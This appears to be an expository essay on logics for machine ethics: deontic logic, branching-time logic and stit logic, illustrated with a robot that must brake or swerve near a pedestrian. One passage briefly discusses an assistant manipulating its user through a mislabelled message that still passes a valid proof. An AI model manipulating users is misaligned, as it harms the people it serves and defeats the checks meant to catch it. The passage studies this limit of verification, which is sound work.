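# Branching-time logics of agency and obligation as a basis for formal machine ethics

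## What a formal machine ethics must be able to say

Machine ethics, a field shared between computer science and moral philosophy, studies how to build machines that behave in ethically acceptable ways. *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, starts from the situation that creates the need for it, in which a machine can do its job in several ways and needs some means of making an ethically informed choice among them. *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), surveyed the field and found 49 papers describing 48 machines of this kind. Fear of harm motivates much of the work, and some researchers also hope that programming an ethical theory will help people understand it better.

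The survey uses the philosopher James Moor's scale of ethical agents. An assembly-line robot that takes over a worker's job has an ethical impact, even without any ethics in its design. An aeroplane's autopilot is implicitly ethical because its designers built it to be safe. An explicit ethical agent works from ethical premises that a reader could find in its program. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements, and so far only humans qualify. Formal machine ethics aims to build explicit ethical agents, with their premises written as formulas of a logic.

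If the duties, facts and available actions are all formulas, a computer can derive "this action is permitted" from them and name the rule behind each step, so that a person can check the derivation. The idea that robots should act only on such proofs goes back at least to *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, a symposium paper listed by AAAI (2005), and *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006). Developers steer today's deployed language models with written specifications and training instead of proofs about duties. For example, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a document of intended behaviour that the company uses to train and evaluate its models. Drechsler and Plump (2026) point out in *Formal Raising* that such training can strongly discourage a behaviour and still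 leave some probability that it occurs. A proof can rule out the behaviour, but only within the model of the world that the proof assumes.

A proof that an action is permitted shows that the action conforms to a stated code, provided the action has been described correctly. Drechsler and Plump give the case of an assistant that must not manipulate its user. The reasoning program receives each candidate message with a label, "manipulative" or "not manipulative", and reasons correctly from the labels. If a manipulative message is labelled "not manipulative", the proof is still valid, but the user is manipulated. The duties in the code may also be wrong or disputed. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) notes that many well-known dilemmas have no agreed answer, so nobody can verify a machine simply by checking that it produces the correct one. Some researchers conclude that a machine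 should not act where people disagree, but Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that declining to act is itself a morally significant choice.

Two members of Nallur's group, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, go further and hold that machine learning alone cannot automate ethics. They argue that every ethical principle is a declarative sentence, and that applying one requires taking account of circumstances that no past data contain. Their claim is too strong as stated, because language models now take declarative sentences as input, and OpenAI's specification consists of them. The better argument for logic is that it provides a derivation, which training does not.

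Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its specialists have complained that builders of ethical machines ignore it. In the preface to *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) write that researchers in machine ethics seem to have overlooked conflicting duties and the known paradoxes of deontic logic. They give no count to support this, and the 2006 robot proposal did discuss one such paradox, Roderick Chisholm's puzzle about duties that apply because someone has broken another duty. Still, anyone who wants to prove things about duties needs to know what the existing logics can express, and those logics grew out of the logic of necessity and possibility.

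### Worlds, boxes and diamonds

We will use one small example throughout. A robot, R, is driving toward a pedestrian, H. R can brake or swerve, and at the same moment H can stay put or step aside. They collide in only one of the four possible outcomes, when R swerves and H steps aside into R's new path.

Ordinary propositional logic treats sentences as true or false and joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Write *hit* for "R and H collide". Propositional logic can describe an outcome in which *hit* is false, but it has no way to add that *hit* could have been true. Modal logic adds this. It starts from a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. In the example the four outcomes can play that part. Next comes an accessibility relation, which fixes, for each world, the worlds that count as possible from there. Two operators then have exact meanings:

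- □p ("necessarily p") is true at a world if p is true at every world accessible from it.
- ◇p ("possibly p") is true at a world if p is true at one or more worlds accessible from it.

Each operator can be defined from the other, since ◇p is equivalent to ¬□¬p. If all four outcomes are accessible from one another, then ◇*hit* is true everywhere, □*hit* is false everywhere, and □(*hit* → *swerve*) is true because R swerves in the only outcome with a collision.

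The meaning of accessibility depends on the subject. For knowledge, the accessible worlds are those compatible with what someone knows. For obligation, they are the worlds where everything is as it ought to be. Each reading places its own conditions on the relation, and many conditions have a matching formula. If every world is accessible from itself, then □p → p holds, which means that whatever is necessary is true. This condition suits knowledge, since whatever is known is true, but not obligation, since people break their duties.

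One modal logic, called S5, turns up constantly in the logic of agency. Its accessibility relation sorts the worlds into groups, and inside a group every world is accessible from every world, itself included. To ordinary propositional logic S5 adds three axioms and a rule:

- □(p → q) → (□p → □q), known as K: if an implication is necessary and its first part is too, so is its second.
- □p → p, known as T.
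- ◇p → □◇p, known as 5: what is possible is necessarily possible.
- The rule of necessitation: from a proof of p, infer □p.

In S5, a string of modal operators reduces to the last one, so if p is possibly necessary (◇□p), then p is necessary. S5 suits situations like the one in the street, where the same four outcomes are possible whichever one occurs.

A model is a set of worlds with an accessibility relation and a record of which basic sentences are true at each world. A formula is valid if it is true at every world of every model of the relevant kind, and provable if it can be derived using only the axioms and rules. A logic is *sound* if every provable formula is valid. Without soundness, a proof that an action is permitted does not establish that it is, because the rules might prove falsehoods. A logic is *complete* if every valid formula is provable.

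A logic is *decidable* if some program, given any formula, always halts and correctly reports whether the formula is valid. Predicate logic, which adds "for all" and "there is" to propositional logic, is sound and complete but undecidable. A program can eventually find a proof of any valid formula, but it may search forever on an invalid one. A robot with half a second to choose between braking and swerving cannot use a search like that. Even when a logic is decidable, the program may take a very long time to halt. S5 is sound, complete and decidable.

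### Standard deontic logic

Scholars noticed long before modern logic that necessity and obligation behave alike in several ways. For example, "possible" means "not necessarily not", just as "permitted" means "not obligatory not". The first symbolic logic of obligation, Ernst Mally's system of 1926, nevertheless failed. McNamara recounts in *Deontic Logic* that one could prove in it that something ought to be the case if and only if it is the case. Deontic logic became an active field only after Georg Henrik von Wright modelled the logic of obligation on modal logic in 1951.

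The benchmark that came out of this is standard deontic logic, or SDL, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) calls the most cited and studied system in the field. SDL adds one operator to propositional logic. Op means "it ought to be that p". Permission is an abbreviation: p is permitted if ¬O¬p, and forbidden if O¬p. The axioms and rules are these:

- Every tautology of propositional logic is an axiom.
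- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) is an axiom. It is K again, with O for □.
- Op → ¬O¬p is an axiom, often called D: if p ought to be, then its opposite is not also something that ought to be.
- From p and p → q, infer q (modus ponens).
- From a proof of p, infer Op.

The last rule applies only to theorems. "R swerves" is not a theorem of logic, so the rule does not allow the step from "R swerves" to "R ought to swerve". The rule does have the odd result that O(*hit* ∨ ¬*hit*) is provable, meaning that it ought to be that there either is or is not a collision. The encyclopedia treats this as a convenience that keeps SDL within a well-understood class of modal logics.

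The models again consist of possible worlds. From each world, certain worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory holds there, and Op is true if p holds at all of them. The only condition is that from each world, at least one world must be acceptable. This makes D valid, because if Op and O¬p were both true, p and ¬p would both hold at some acceptable world, which is impossible. A world need not be acceptable from itself, so Op → p is not valid and duties can go unfulfilled. SDL is sound and complete for these models, and it is decidable.

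A proof of permission in SDL can be very short. Suppose R's code contains O*brake*, "it ought to be that R brakes". Axiom D and modus ponens then give ¬O¬*brake*, which by definition means that braking is permitted.

The proof works only because the code lists braking as a duty. If the code contained only O¬*hit*, "it ought to be that there is no collision", SDL could not prove that braking is permitted, because O¬*hit* is compatible with a further, unlisted duty not to brake. In general, from a consistent list of plain duties with no permissions, SDL can prove that something is permitted only if the list already makes it obligatory. To prove any other permission, a modeller has to write permissions into the code, or fix a particular model and check that it contains no contrary duty.

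### Who acts, when, and with what alternatives

Suppose the modeller fixes a model and counts the three outcomes without a collision as acceptable. Then O¬*hit* is true, and braking and swerving are each permitted but not obligatory, which is reasonable. But O(*swerve* → *stay*) is also true, meaning that it ought to be that if R swerves, H stays put. This is logically equivalent to O(*aside* → *brake*), meaning that it ought to be that if H steps aside, R brakes. A traffic lawyer would see two different rules, one placing a burden on the pedestrian and the other on the robot. They are interchangeable in SDL because O applies to states of affairs and cannot specify who must bring them about.

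Writing the agent into the basic sentence does not solve this problem. If *brake* abbreviates "R brakes", SDL still treats it as a single letter, so O*brake* leaves open whether the duty is R's or belongs to a remote operator who ought to make R brake. SDL also loses finer distinctions. The encyclopedia contrasts Jane Doe's duty not to light a candle with a duty to bring it about that the candle is not lit. The second duty is stronger, since she may have to lock the candle away from everybody else. Similarly, R's duty not to cause a collision differs from a duty to guarantee that none happens, since H's movements may put the guarantee beyond R's power. Expressing this difference requires an operator for what an agent sees to, alongside the operator for what ought to be.

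SDL also does not represent time. It evaluates formulas at worlds, and those worlds have no earlier or later moments. But "R ought to brake" may be true while R approaches H and pointless a second later, once R has swerved. People take on duties by promising and discharge them by performing. Some duties exist only because of past wrongs. An example from the encyclopedia is a parent's duty to lock the front door at night, which nobody would have if there had never been theft or murder. If the acceptable worlds are those in which no one has ever broken a norm, that duty disappears.

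The division into acceptable and unacceptable worlds also leaves out R's alternatives, because it does not show which worlds R can reach by acting. R cannot choose the outcome "R swerves and H stays"; it can only choose to swerve, and H determines whether H stays. A formalism that lists actions does not automatically capture this. The demonstration program by Drechsler and Plump compares candidate actions directly, but it gives each action one fixed set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the action endangers human life or involves a deliberate lie. Swerving has no such fixed set, because it endangers life only if H steps aside. To express the robot's duties, a formalism must represent an action as narrowing down the possible outcomes without selecting one.

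Comparing such actions also requires more than dividing outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. The encyclopedia describes a version of SDL that ranks the worlds and counts the best ones as acceptable, assuming that there always are best ones. The resulting logic is still SDL, so a ranking does not by itself add agents or times. But it keeps information that the simple division discards, such as whether one collision-free outcome is better than another. The robot example ranks outcomes by number, with higher numbers being better. In Case 1, getting past a pedestrian who stays put is worth somewhat more than braking, while in Case 2 the two are worth the same.

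| R | H | Collision? | Value in Case 1 | Value in Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brakes | stays | no | 8 | 8 |
| brakes | steps aside | no | 8 | 8 |
| swerves | stays | no | 10 | 8 |
| swerves | steps aside | yes | 0 | 0 |

R's choice determines whether the outcome is in the upper two rows or the lower two, and H's choice determines which of those two rows it is.

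## Modelling time: moments, histories and what is settled

The four outcomes in the robot example are courses of events that are the same until R and H move and differ from then on. Branching-time logic represents such a situation as a tree. The name "branching time" has stuck, although Giuseppe Spolaore and Alberto Zanardo admit in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Branching Time* that it can mislead, because histories branch and time does not.

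### Building the tree

In the main entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025), Spolaore and Zanardo define a tree as a set of moments with a relation ≺, "earlier than". A moment is everything that is going on at one instant. The relation has to meet four conditions:

- No moment is earlier than itself.
- If m is earlier than m′, and m′ is earlier than m″, then m is earlier than m″.
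- If two different moments are both earlier than a third, then one of the two is earlier than the other. This is *no backward branching*.
- For any two moments, some moment is comparable with both, which means that it is identical to, earlier than or later than each of them. This is *connection*.

The third condition makes the past of every moment a single line. Together with the fourth, it implies that any two moments have some moment at or before both of them, so all moments belong to a single tree.

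In the street example, let m0 be a moment when R is approaching H, and m1 the moment when both make their moves. m1 has four next moments, one for each outcome, and each starts a branch that continues forever without dividing again. So m0 ≺ m1, and m1 precedes all four next moments, but none of those four precedes another.

A history is a maximal chain of moments. A set of moments is a chain if, for any two of them, one is earlier than the other, and a chain is maximal if no other moment can be added to it while keeping it a chain. The set {m0, m1} is a chain but not a history, because later moments can be added to it. The tree has four histories, listed here in the same order as the rows of the earlier table: h1 (R brakes, H stays), h2 (R brakes, H steps aside), h3 (R swerves, H stays) and h4 (R swerves, H steps aside, and they collide). All four pass through m0 and m1.

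The principle of no backward branching says that each moment has only one past, even though a robot standing at the kerb might have got there by braking or by swerving. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu, in a 2001 book quoted by Spolaore and Zanardo, accept that the same *state* can follow incompatible earlier states. But a moment is a particular event, so two stops with different pasts are different moments, however alike they look. This suits a logic of duty, since what R owes H at the kerb may depend on how R got there.

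### Truth at a moment on a history

At m1 one history leads to a collision and three do not, so the moment alone does not fix whether a collision is coming. The logic therefore evaluates every formula at a pair m/h, where h is a history through m. "Not" and "and" work as usual, and the other clauses are:

- Pφ ("it was the case that φ") is true at m/h if φ is true at m′/h for some m′ earlier than m.
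- Fφ ("it will be the case that φ") is true at m/h if φ is true at m′/h for some m′ on h later than m.
- □φ ("it is settled that φ") is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ through m.
- ◇φ is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for at least one history h′ through m.

Hφ ("it has always been that φ") abbreviates ¬P¬φ, and Gφ ("it will always be that φ") abbreviates ¬F¬φ. P and F range over earlier and later moments on a single history, while □ ranges over all the histories through the current moment m. Since any history through m is possible from any other, □ obeys the rules of S5.

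What is settled changes with time. Every history through a later moment also passes through the earlier ones, so possibilities only disappear. Suppose events follow h4. The collision happens one second after m1, at a moment that only h4 passes through. At that moment, P◇*brake* is true because R could still brake at m1, while ◇P*brake* is false because it is no longer possible that R braked. The English sentence "R could have braked" can mean either, but blaming R requires the first formula to be true. Arthur Prior, the logician who founded this field, recommended asking of any supposed possibility when it was possible.

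The modeller also has to decide whether the truth of a basic sentence may depend on the history as well as the moment. It did in the last paragraph, where *brake* was true at m1/h1 and m1/h2 but false at m1/h3 and m1/h4. Some logicians allow this and others do not. If basic sentences depend on the moment alone, p ↔ □p is valid for each of them, and R's move would already be settled at the moment R makes it. A modeller who takes that option has to describe the move by its result a moment later. But this option has a technical advantage. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* reports that validity in this logic is decidable if basic sentences depend only on the moment, and that no result either way was known for history-dependent ones.

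### Two readings of "will"

The clause for F above is the *Ockhamist* reading, which Prior named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. On this reading, "it will be" is true or false relative to one given history. On the *Peircean* reading, named after C. S. Peirce, formulas are true or false at moments alone, and Fφ is true at m only if every history through m contains a later moment where φ is true, so "will" means "will inevitably". The table gives the values of "someone will be hit" and some related formulas at m1, with F in its Ockhamist sense.

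| Formula at m1 | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F*hit* (someone will be hit) | false | false | false | true |
| □F*hit* (this is settled) | false | false | false | false |
| □¬F*hit* (it is settled that nobody will be hit) | false | false | false | false |
| ◇F*hit* (someone may yet be hit) | true | true | true | true |

The Peircean F is the Ockhamist □F, so the Peircean "someone will be hit" has the same values as the second row. It is false on every history, including the one that ends in a collision. The Peircean "nobody will ever be hit" is also false.

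The oddity is sharper with a clock. Write F(1)φ for "in one second, φ". On the Peircean reading, "in one second there will be a collision" and "in one second there will be no collision" are both false at m1, so F(1)*hit* ∨ F(1)¬*hit* fails. Most logicians find that hard to accept. The Peircean reading also can't support the ordinary remark, after a collision, that it was going to happen, because F*hit* was false a second before *hit* became true. The Ockhamist reading can, because it makes φ → HFφ valid, so whatever is the case was always going to be.

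The Ockhamist language is fairly clearly the better choice for a formal ethics. It can express everything the Peircean language can, by writing □F, and more, such as ◇GFφ, "possibly, φ will keep happening again and again". It also separates what R does on a history from what is inevitable, a distinction that any account of R's actions will need.

### Prior's problem and Kripke's tree

Prior came to these questions from theology. He wanted to know whether human freedom is compatible with God's foreknowledge, and so what to say about *future contingents*, statements about the future that are neither necessary nor impossible (Øhrstrøm 2023, *Highlights in the Development of Tense-Logic*). He first presented a logic of tenses in Wellington, New Zealand, in August 1954. While preparing the lecture, he wrote that he might later work on how tense-logic and deontic logic interact, though that was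 "way up in the air at present".

The puzzle that drove him was the Master Argument of the ancient philosopher Diodorus, whose details have not survived. Prior reconstructed it, and he also discussed a similar argument with explicit time spans. Applied to the street at m1, it goes like this:

1. Suppose a collision will happen in one second: F(1)*hit*.
2. Then one second ago a collision was two seconds off: P(1)F(2)*hit*.
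3. The past is settled, so □P(1)F(2)*hit*.
4. Necessarily, if a collision was two seconds off one second ago, it is one second off now. So □F(1)*hit*.

Whatever will happen is therefore inevitable, and R never had an alternative. On the Ockhamist reading, the step from 2 to 3 fails. P(1)F(2)*hit* is true at m1/h4 and false at m1/h1, because the sentence is in the past tense but is partly about the future. On the Peircean reading, the step from 1 to 2 can fail, since a collision that is unavoidable now may have been avoidable a second ago. Prior thought giving up the necessity of the past was very problematic, and he preferred the Peircean system. Later logicians have mostly preferred the Ockhamist one. If a modeller who follows them adds "whatever was the case is settled" as a general axiom, R's alternatives disappear. The principle is safe only for sentences with no hidden reference to the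 future.

The tree model of time came from Saul Kripke. In a letter of 3 September 1958, which Ploug and Øhrstrøm (2011) published in *Branching time, indeterminism and tense logic*, Kripke, then 17, pointed out an error in one of Prior's books. He suggested that if the future is undetermined, there are "several possibilities for what the next moment may be like", several more after each of those, and so on. Ploug and Øhrstrøm call this the first presentation of branching time as a logical system. Prior may have been ready for the idea, since Øhrstrøm and González (2022) argue in *Prior’s big Y and the Idea of Branching Time* that he had worked with a similar one the year before.

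Prior's first Ockhamist models, from the mid-1960s, marked one line through the tree as the actual course of events. By 1967 he had dropped the line and evaluated formulas at a moment on a history, which is the m/h of the clauses above. But a bystander at m1 who exclaims "someone will be hit!" does not specify a history, so a further rule is needed to determine whether the exclamation is true. Richmond Thomason published such a rule in 1970. A statement is true at a moment if it is true on all histories through that moment, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. By this rule the bystander's exclamation is neither true nor false, although "in one second there will be a collision or there will not" is true.

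Other logicians have tried to bring back the marked line, which Belnap and Mitchell Green named the "thin red line" when they criticised it in 1994. Suppose h4 is the marked history. If "will" always refers to the marked line, then at any moment after R has braked, every statement of the form "it will be that φ" is false, because no later moment lies on h4. Giving each moment its own line avoids this problem. Belnap and Green objected that a later moment would need to have the same line as any earlier one, so all four next moments would have to lie on the line of m1 and the tree could not branch. But the lines need to agree only when the later moment lies on the earlier one's line, and Øhrstrøm quotes a 1996 e-mail in which Belnap conceded the oversight.

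Someone proving that a robot is safe can mostly ignore this dispute, because the proof must cover every history that could come about and so doesn't depend on which one is actual.

### The computer scientists' version: CTL*

Computer scientists needed similar trees to check programs. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed a temporal logic in which the successive states of a running program serve as moments. That logic, now called LTL, describes one run at a time. A program that responds to its surroundings has many possible runs, and CTL*, which Allen Emerson and Joseph Halpern introduced in 1985, describes them together.

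CTL* starts from a transition system, which consists of states, a relation that fixes which states can directly follow which, and a list of the basic sentences true at each state. The corresponding tree starts at one state and branches to each possible successor, then to each of their successors, and so on without end. If R can reach the state "stopped" by two routes, the transition system contains that state once, but the tree contains it twice, with two different pasts. The tree therefore has no backward branching, even though the routes merge in the transition system.

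The path quantifiers of CTL*, ∀ ("on all paths") and ∃ ("on some path"), are □ and ◇ under other names. A path begins at the current state, whereas a history also includes the past. CTL* in its usual form has no past operators, so this difference does not affect the truth of any formula. The 2020 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) sets out other differences between the logics.

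| | Ockhamist tree logic | CTL* |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas are true or false at | a moment on a history | a state on a path |
| Order of moments on a history | any linear order | 0, 1, 2, 3, … without end |
| Does the future include the present? | no | yes |
| "At the next moment" | not in the basic language | Xφ |
| Past operators | P and H | none |
| Basic sentences depend on | the moment, and the history if the modeller wishes | the state only |

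Two of these differences can cause mistakes when a modeller moves a formula from one logic to the other. If no further collision follows, "*hit* now or later" is true in CTL* at the moment of the collision, but Prior's F*hit* is false. In CTL*, *brake* also cannot be true on one path through m1 and false on another, so the modeller has to write X*braked*, "at the next state R has braked", which can vary from path to path.

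CTL, which Emerson and Edmund Clarke introduced in 1982, is the part of CTL* in which a path quantifier stands directly before every temporal operator. It is the computational counterpart of the Peircean logic, as CTL* is of the Ockhamist one. Because of this restriction, the time needed to check a CTL formula against a finite system grows only linearly with the size of each. For CTL* the same task belongs to the harder class PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Whether a CTL* formula is true in at least one model is decidable, but deciding it can take doubly exponential time. Mark Reynolds published a complete set of axioms for CTL* in 2001.

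### Clock ticks and continuous motion

Kripke's tree treated time as discrete, with each moment followed by a next one. Prior noticed this at once and wondered in his reply whether alternative futures presuppose discrete time. Ploug and Øhrstrøm report that Prior soon decided they do not. Whether histories branch does not depend on whether time is discrete or dense.

In discrete time, every moment that has a later one has an immediate successor. In dense time, there is another moment between any two. Continuous time is dense and has no gaps, like the real numbers. The rational numbers are dense but have a gap where the square root of 2 would be. R's controller may issue commands in ticks while R's wheels turn continuously, so neither discrete nor continuous time is wrong in itself. But "at the next moment" makes sense only in discrete time, and in dense time two histories can coincide at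 every moment before noon and differ from noon on. They then share no last moment, so there is no moment at which they divide. A theory of choice needs such a moment, so a modeller who uses dense time has to require that it exist.

A deadline such as "R must stop within two seconds" compares times on different histories, as F(1) did above. The four conditions on trees do not guarantee that this is possible, since one branch may be discrete where another is dense. The usual remedy is to add *instants*, each containing exactly one moment from every history. Belnap, Perloff and Xu found instants suspiciously close to Newton's absolute time and wrote of the doctrine, "We use it, but we don't trust it." Relativity is unlikely to matter for deadlines like this one. The problem does not arise in CTL*, because times on different paths can be compared by counting steps from the root.

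### Do all paths count?

So far □ has ranged over every maximal chain in the tree. Some logicians instead restrict it to a *bundle*, a set of histories chosen by the modeller that must include at least one through each moment. This changes nothing in the street example, because each of the four branches belongs to a single history and so the bundle must contain all four, but it can make a difference when branching never stops.

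Suppose R waits at a crossing for at least one second, and at every second after that it can either set off or wait one second more. In one maximal chain, R waits forever. A bundle can omit this chain, because each moment in the chain also lies on a history where R sets off a little later. It is then settled that R will eventually set off, even though at every point R can wait one second more, whereas with the full tree this is not settled.

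Reynolds found a formula that distinguishes the full tree from the bundle: □G(p → ◇Fp) → ◇G(p → Fp). If p means "R is waiting" and the formula is evaluated at the start, the first half holds in both, since whenever R is waiting it may wait longer. The second half requires a history on which R's waiting never ends, which the full tree contains but the bundle leaves out.

Thomason, and later Belnap and colleagues, argued that bundles lead to contradictory assertions about cases roughly like this one. Johan van Benthem replied, in effect, that a modeller has no reason to quantify over more histories than the purpose requires. His view seems acceptable for machine ethics as long as the modeller states the restriction. If R's engineers have independently shown that R never waits forever, the modeller is right to leave out the history in which it does. If they have not, a modeller who leaves it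 out is implicitly assuming that R does its duty.

The choice between bundled and full trees also affects what can be proved. Full trees are a special case of bundled trees, so every formula valid in all bundled trees is also valid in all full trees. Bundled trees have a complete set of axioms and a decision procedure. Reynolds proposed axioms for full trees in 2003 and sketched a completeness proof, but the full proof had not appeared by the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A program that uses only the axioms for bundled trees will therefore prove only formulas that are valid on both views, but on the full-tree view it will miss some valid formulas, such as Reynolds's.

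A tree can also have too few histories. Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron object that a tree cannot represent a moment at which everything might stop but might also continue. The shorter course of events would be part of a longer chain, so it would not be maximal, as a history must be. When modelling a machine, this is easy to fix by adding a branch on which the machine is switched off.

### Does the tree assume an open future?

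A tree with four histories through m1 seems to imply that the future is open. Many philosophers and physicists doubt that it is, and R is an especially hard case because it runs a program. The program and the sensor readings may have allowed only one move. If H is equally predictable, the true tree has a single history and R never had an alternative.

But a tree can represent just part of the universe. Spolaore and Zanardo describe it as representing the possible developments of *a given system*, and the modeller decides what the system includes. A model of the street might include the road, R's manoeuvres and H's possible steps, and leave out R's code and H's intentions. Its histories are then the courses of events compatible with the facts it includes. Computer scientists routinely read the branches of CTL* this way without inferring that the computer is indeterministic. Even Prior, who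 believed in an open future, regarded moments and histories as useful constructions rather than things that exist.

This reply is enough for verification. If R hits nobody on any history in the model, and the actual history is in the model, then R hits nobody on the actual history, whether or not the other histories were ever physically possible.

However, the reply changes the meaning of □. "Settled" now means "fixed by what the model includes". A model that leaves out R's code makes ◇*brake* true at m1, and a model that includes the code may make it false. Whether R could have braked, and so whether anyone can fault it for swerving, then depends partly on the model's level of detail. Belnap, Perloff and Xu wanted possibilities to be objective, and they warned against reading ◇ as "for all one knows". Someone who does not know how R reached the kerb has several pasts to consider, but a tree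 allows each moment only one, so representing ignorance requires a separate operator.

One can model a robot with a branching tree without settling whether the tree is literally true, but those who take it literally face further objections. David Lewis complained that if two futures are equally ours, one with a sea fight and one without, "it will be both ways". Belnap and colleagues answered that F(1)φ ∧ F(1)¬φ is false at every m/h. This is correct, but it gives up the common assumption that tomorrow will settle the matter in one absolute way. Appeals to quantum mechanics do not settle the question either, because the many-worlds interpretation is fundamentally deterministic. Under certain natural assumptions, the known fundamental laws also work equally well in both directions of time, so an argument from physics for an open future may also imply an open past.

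The model of the street needs a record of which differences between its branches are due to R and which are due to H. The relation ≺ does not provide one.

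## Modelling agents: choices and what they guarantee

Stit logic (short for "sees to it that") adds that record. In this logic, an agent acts by ruling out some of the histories that are still possible. When R brakes at m1, it rules out h3 and h4, but whether h1 or h2 follows depends on H.

Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces the idea of describing an action by its result to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something so or making it not so. Many modern philosophers instead follow Donald Davidson and treat actions as events. Belnap objects that events have no negations, so a theory of events has trouble with "R refrained from braking". An operator that turns any sentence φ into "R sees to it that φ" produces another sentence, which one can negate or put inside a larger one. Belnap also holds that every obligation is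 an obligation to see to something, and if he is right, a logic of duty must start with this operator.

### Dividing the histories among actions

For each agent and moment m, a stit model divides the histories through m into non-empty choice cells, with each history in exactly one cell. Each cell is an available action, and the action the agent performs at m/h is the cell containing h. At m1, R's cells are the rows of the grid, {h1, h2} (brake) and {h3, h4} (swerve), and H's cells are the columns, {h1, h3} (stay) and {h2, h4} (step aside).

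| | H stays | H steps aside |
|---|---|---|
| **R brakes** | h1 | h2 |
| **R swerves** | h3 | h4 (collision) |

An agent has no real choice at a moment if it has only one cell, which contains every history through that moment. Belnap suggests that most people are in this situation most of the time, and that anyone asleep certainly is.

As Canavotto (2020) points out in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, the word "choice" implies no intention or deliberation here. Even a process that chooses at random therefore counts as an agent in Troquard's (2007) *Independent agents in branching time*. Belnap, however, thought it arguable that the theory of computer programs has no special relevance to agency.

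Two conditions restrict the cells. The first is *no choice between undivided histories*. Two histories are undivided at m if they share some moment later than m, and each agent's cells at m must keep such histories together. All four histories in the example pass through m1, so they are undivided at m0 and R has only one cell there. R may already have computed at m0 that it will brake, but in the model it does not brake until m1.

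The second condition is *independence of agents*. Whichever cell each agent chooses, at least one history must lie in all the chosen cells. The grid meets this condition because none of its four boxes is empty. A box may hold several histories. If the road were icy, the box "R swerves and H stays" might contain one history in which R skids and one in which it does not, and neither agent would control which came about.

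### What each agent sees to

The cells give exact meanings to two operators:

- *Chellas stit*: [i]φ is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the cell of agent i that contains h.
- *Deliberative stit*: [i dstit]φ is true at m/h if [i]φ is true there and φ is false at m/h″ for at least one history h″ through m.

Deliberative stit is thus [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ. Each operator can be defined from the other, since [i]φ is equivalent to [i dstit]φ ∨ □φ.

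Brian Chellas published the first logic of agency with an explicit semantics in 1969, but his operator differs from the one that now bears his name. Troquard explains that Chellas evaluated his operator one step after the choice and did not assume independence. Franz von Kutschera proposed the deliberative operator in 1986, and John Horty arrived at it separately a few years later. Horty and Belnap compared it with its rivals in *The deliberative stit* (1995). The name "deliberative" alludes to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate only about future matters that could turn out otherwise.

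To apply the operators to the street, write *safe* for ¬F*hit*, "nobody will be hit". The table gives values at m1.

| Formula at m1 | h1: brakes, stays | h2: brakes, aside | h3: swerves, stays | h4: swerves, aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *safe* | true | true | true | false |
| [R]*safe* | true | true | false | false |
| [H]*safe* | true | false | true | false |
| [R]F*hit* | false | false | false | false |
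| [H]F*hit* | false | false | false | false |

Braking guarantees that nobody is hit, so [R]*safe* is true on h1 and h2. Nobody is hit on h3, but R did not see to that, because its cell also contains h4, where someone is hit. H did see to it, by staying put. On h1, R and H each guarantee safety whatever the other does. Deliberative stit gives the same values here, because neither *safe* nor F*hit* is settled.

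On h4, in the fourth row, R drives into H but does not see to it that anyone is hit, since H might have stayed put. If R's code forbids only seeing to it that someone is hit, swerving does not break the code. To rule out the swerve, the code has to require R to see to it that nobody is hit, or otherwise take account of the risk.

Stit also does not capture the ordinary sense in which R's swerve caused the collision. Canavotto extends the logic with tests for causation, including the "but-for" test used in law. On h4, R's swerve passes that test because there would have been no collision had R braked. But H's step passes it too, so the test alone is not enough to divide the blame between them.

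Belnap and Michael Perloff's original operator, now called the *achievement stit*, is true if an earlier choice by the agent guaranteed the present result and the result could have failed to hold at this same instant. One second after m1, R has seen to it on h1 that no collision is occurring, since none occurs then on h1 or h2, while one does on h4. On h3 this is false of R. The operator suits verdicts about the past, but it requires the instants that Belnap, Perloff and Xu distrusted. Most later work uses the two simpler operators.

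### Refraining and being able

In stit logic, an agent refrains from seeing to φ if it sees to it that it does not see to φ, written [i dstit]¬[i dstit]φ. This requires more than not seeing to φ, since a stone does not see to anyone's safety but does not refrain from doing so either.

This nested formula is equivalent to ¬[i dstit]φ ∧ ◇[i dstit]φ, which means that the agent does not see to φ but could have. Within each of its cells, an agent sees to φ on every history or on none, so an agent that does not see to φ guarantees by its action that it does not. The outer operator adds only the second conjunct, that the agent could have seen to φ. R refrains from seeing to safety on h3 and h4. Nobody is hurt on h3, but R could have seen to safety there and did not. It also follows that refraining from refraining from seeing to φ is the same as seeing to φ.

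Ability is written ◇[i]φ and requires an available cell in which φ holds on every history, which is stronger than the possibility of φ. At m1 a collision is possible, but ◇[R]F*hit* is false because R has no action that guarantees one. Both ◇[R]*safe* and ◇[H]*safe* are true.

These definitions help clarify the phrase "could have done otherwise". If R deliberatively sees to safety, it follows that R could have refrained from doing so, but not that R could have guaranteed a collision. The two are easy to confuse because English often doesn't show whether "not" applies to the action or to its outcome.

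The ability expressed by ◇[i]φ is causal. *Doing without action types* (2020) gives the example of someone who can pick the queen of diamonds without knowing which card it is. Picking that card is one of the available actions, so ◇[i]φ is true, although the person could not do it on request.

### Acting together

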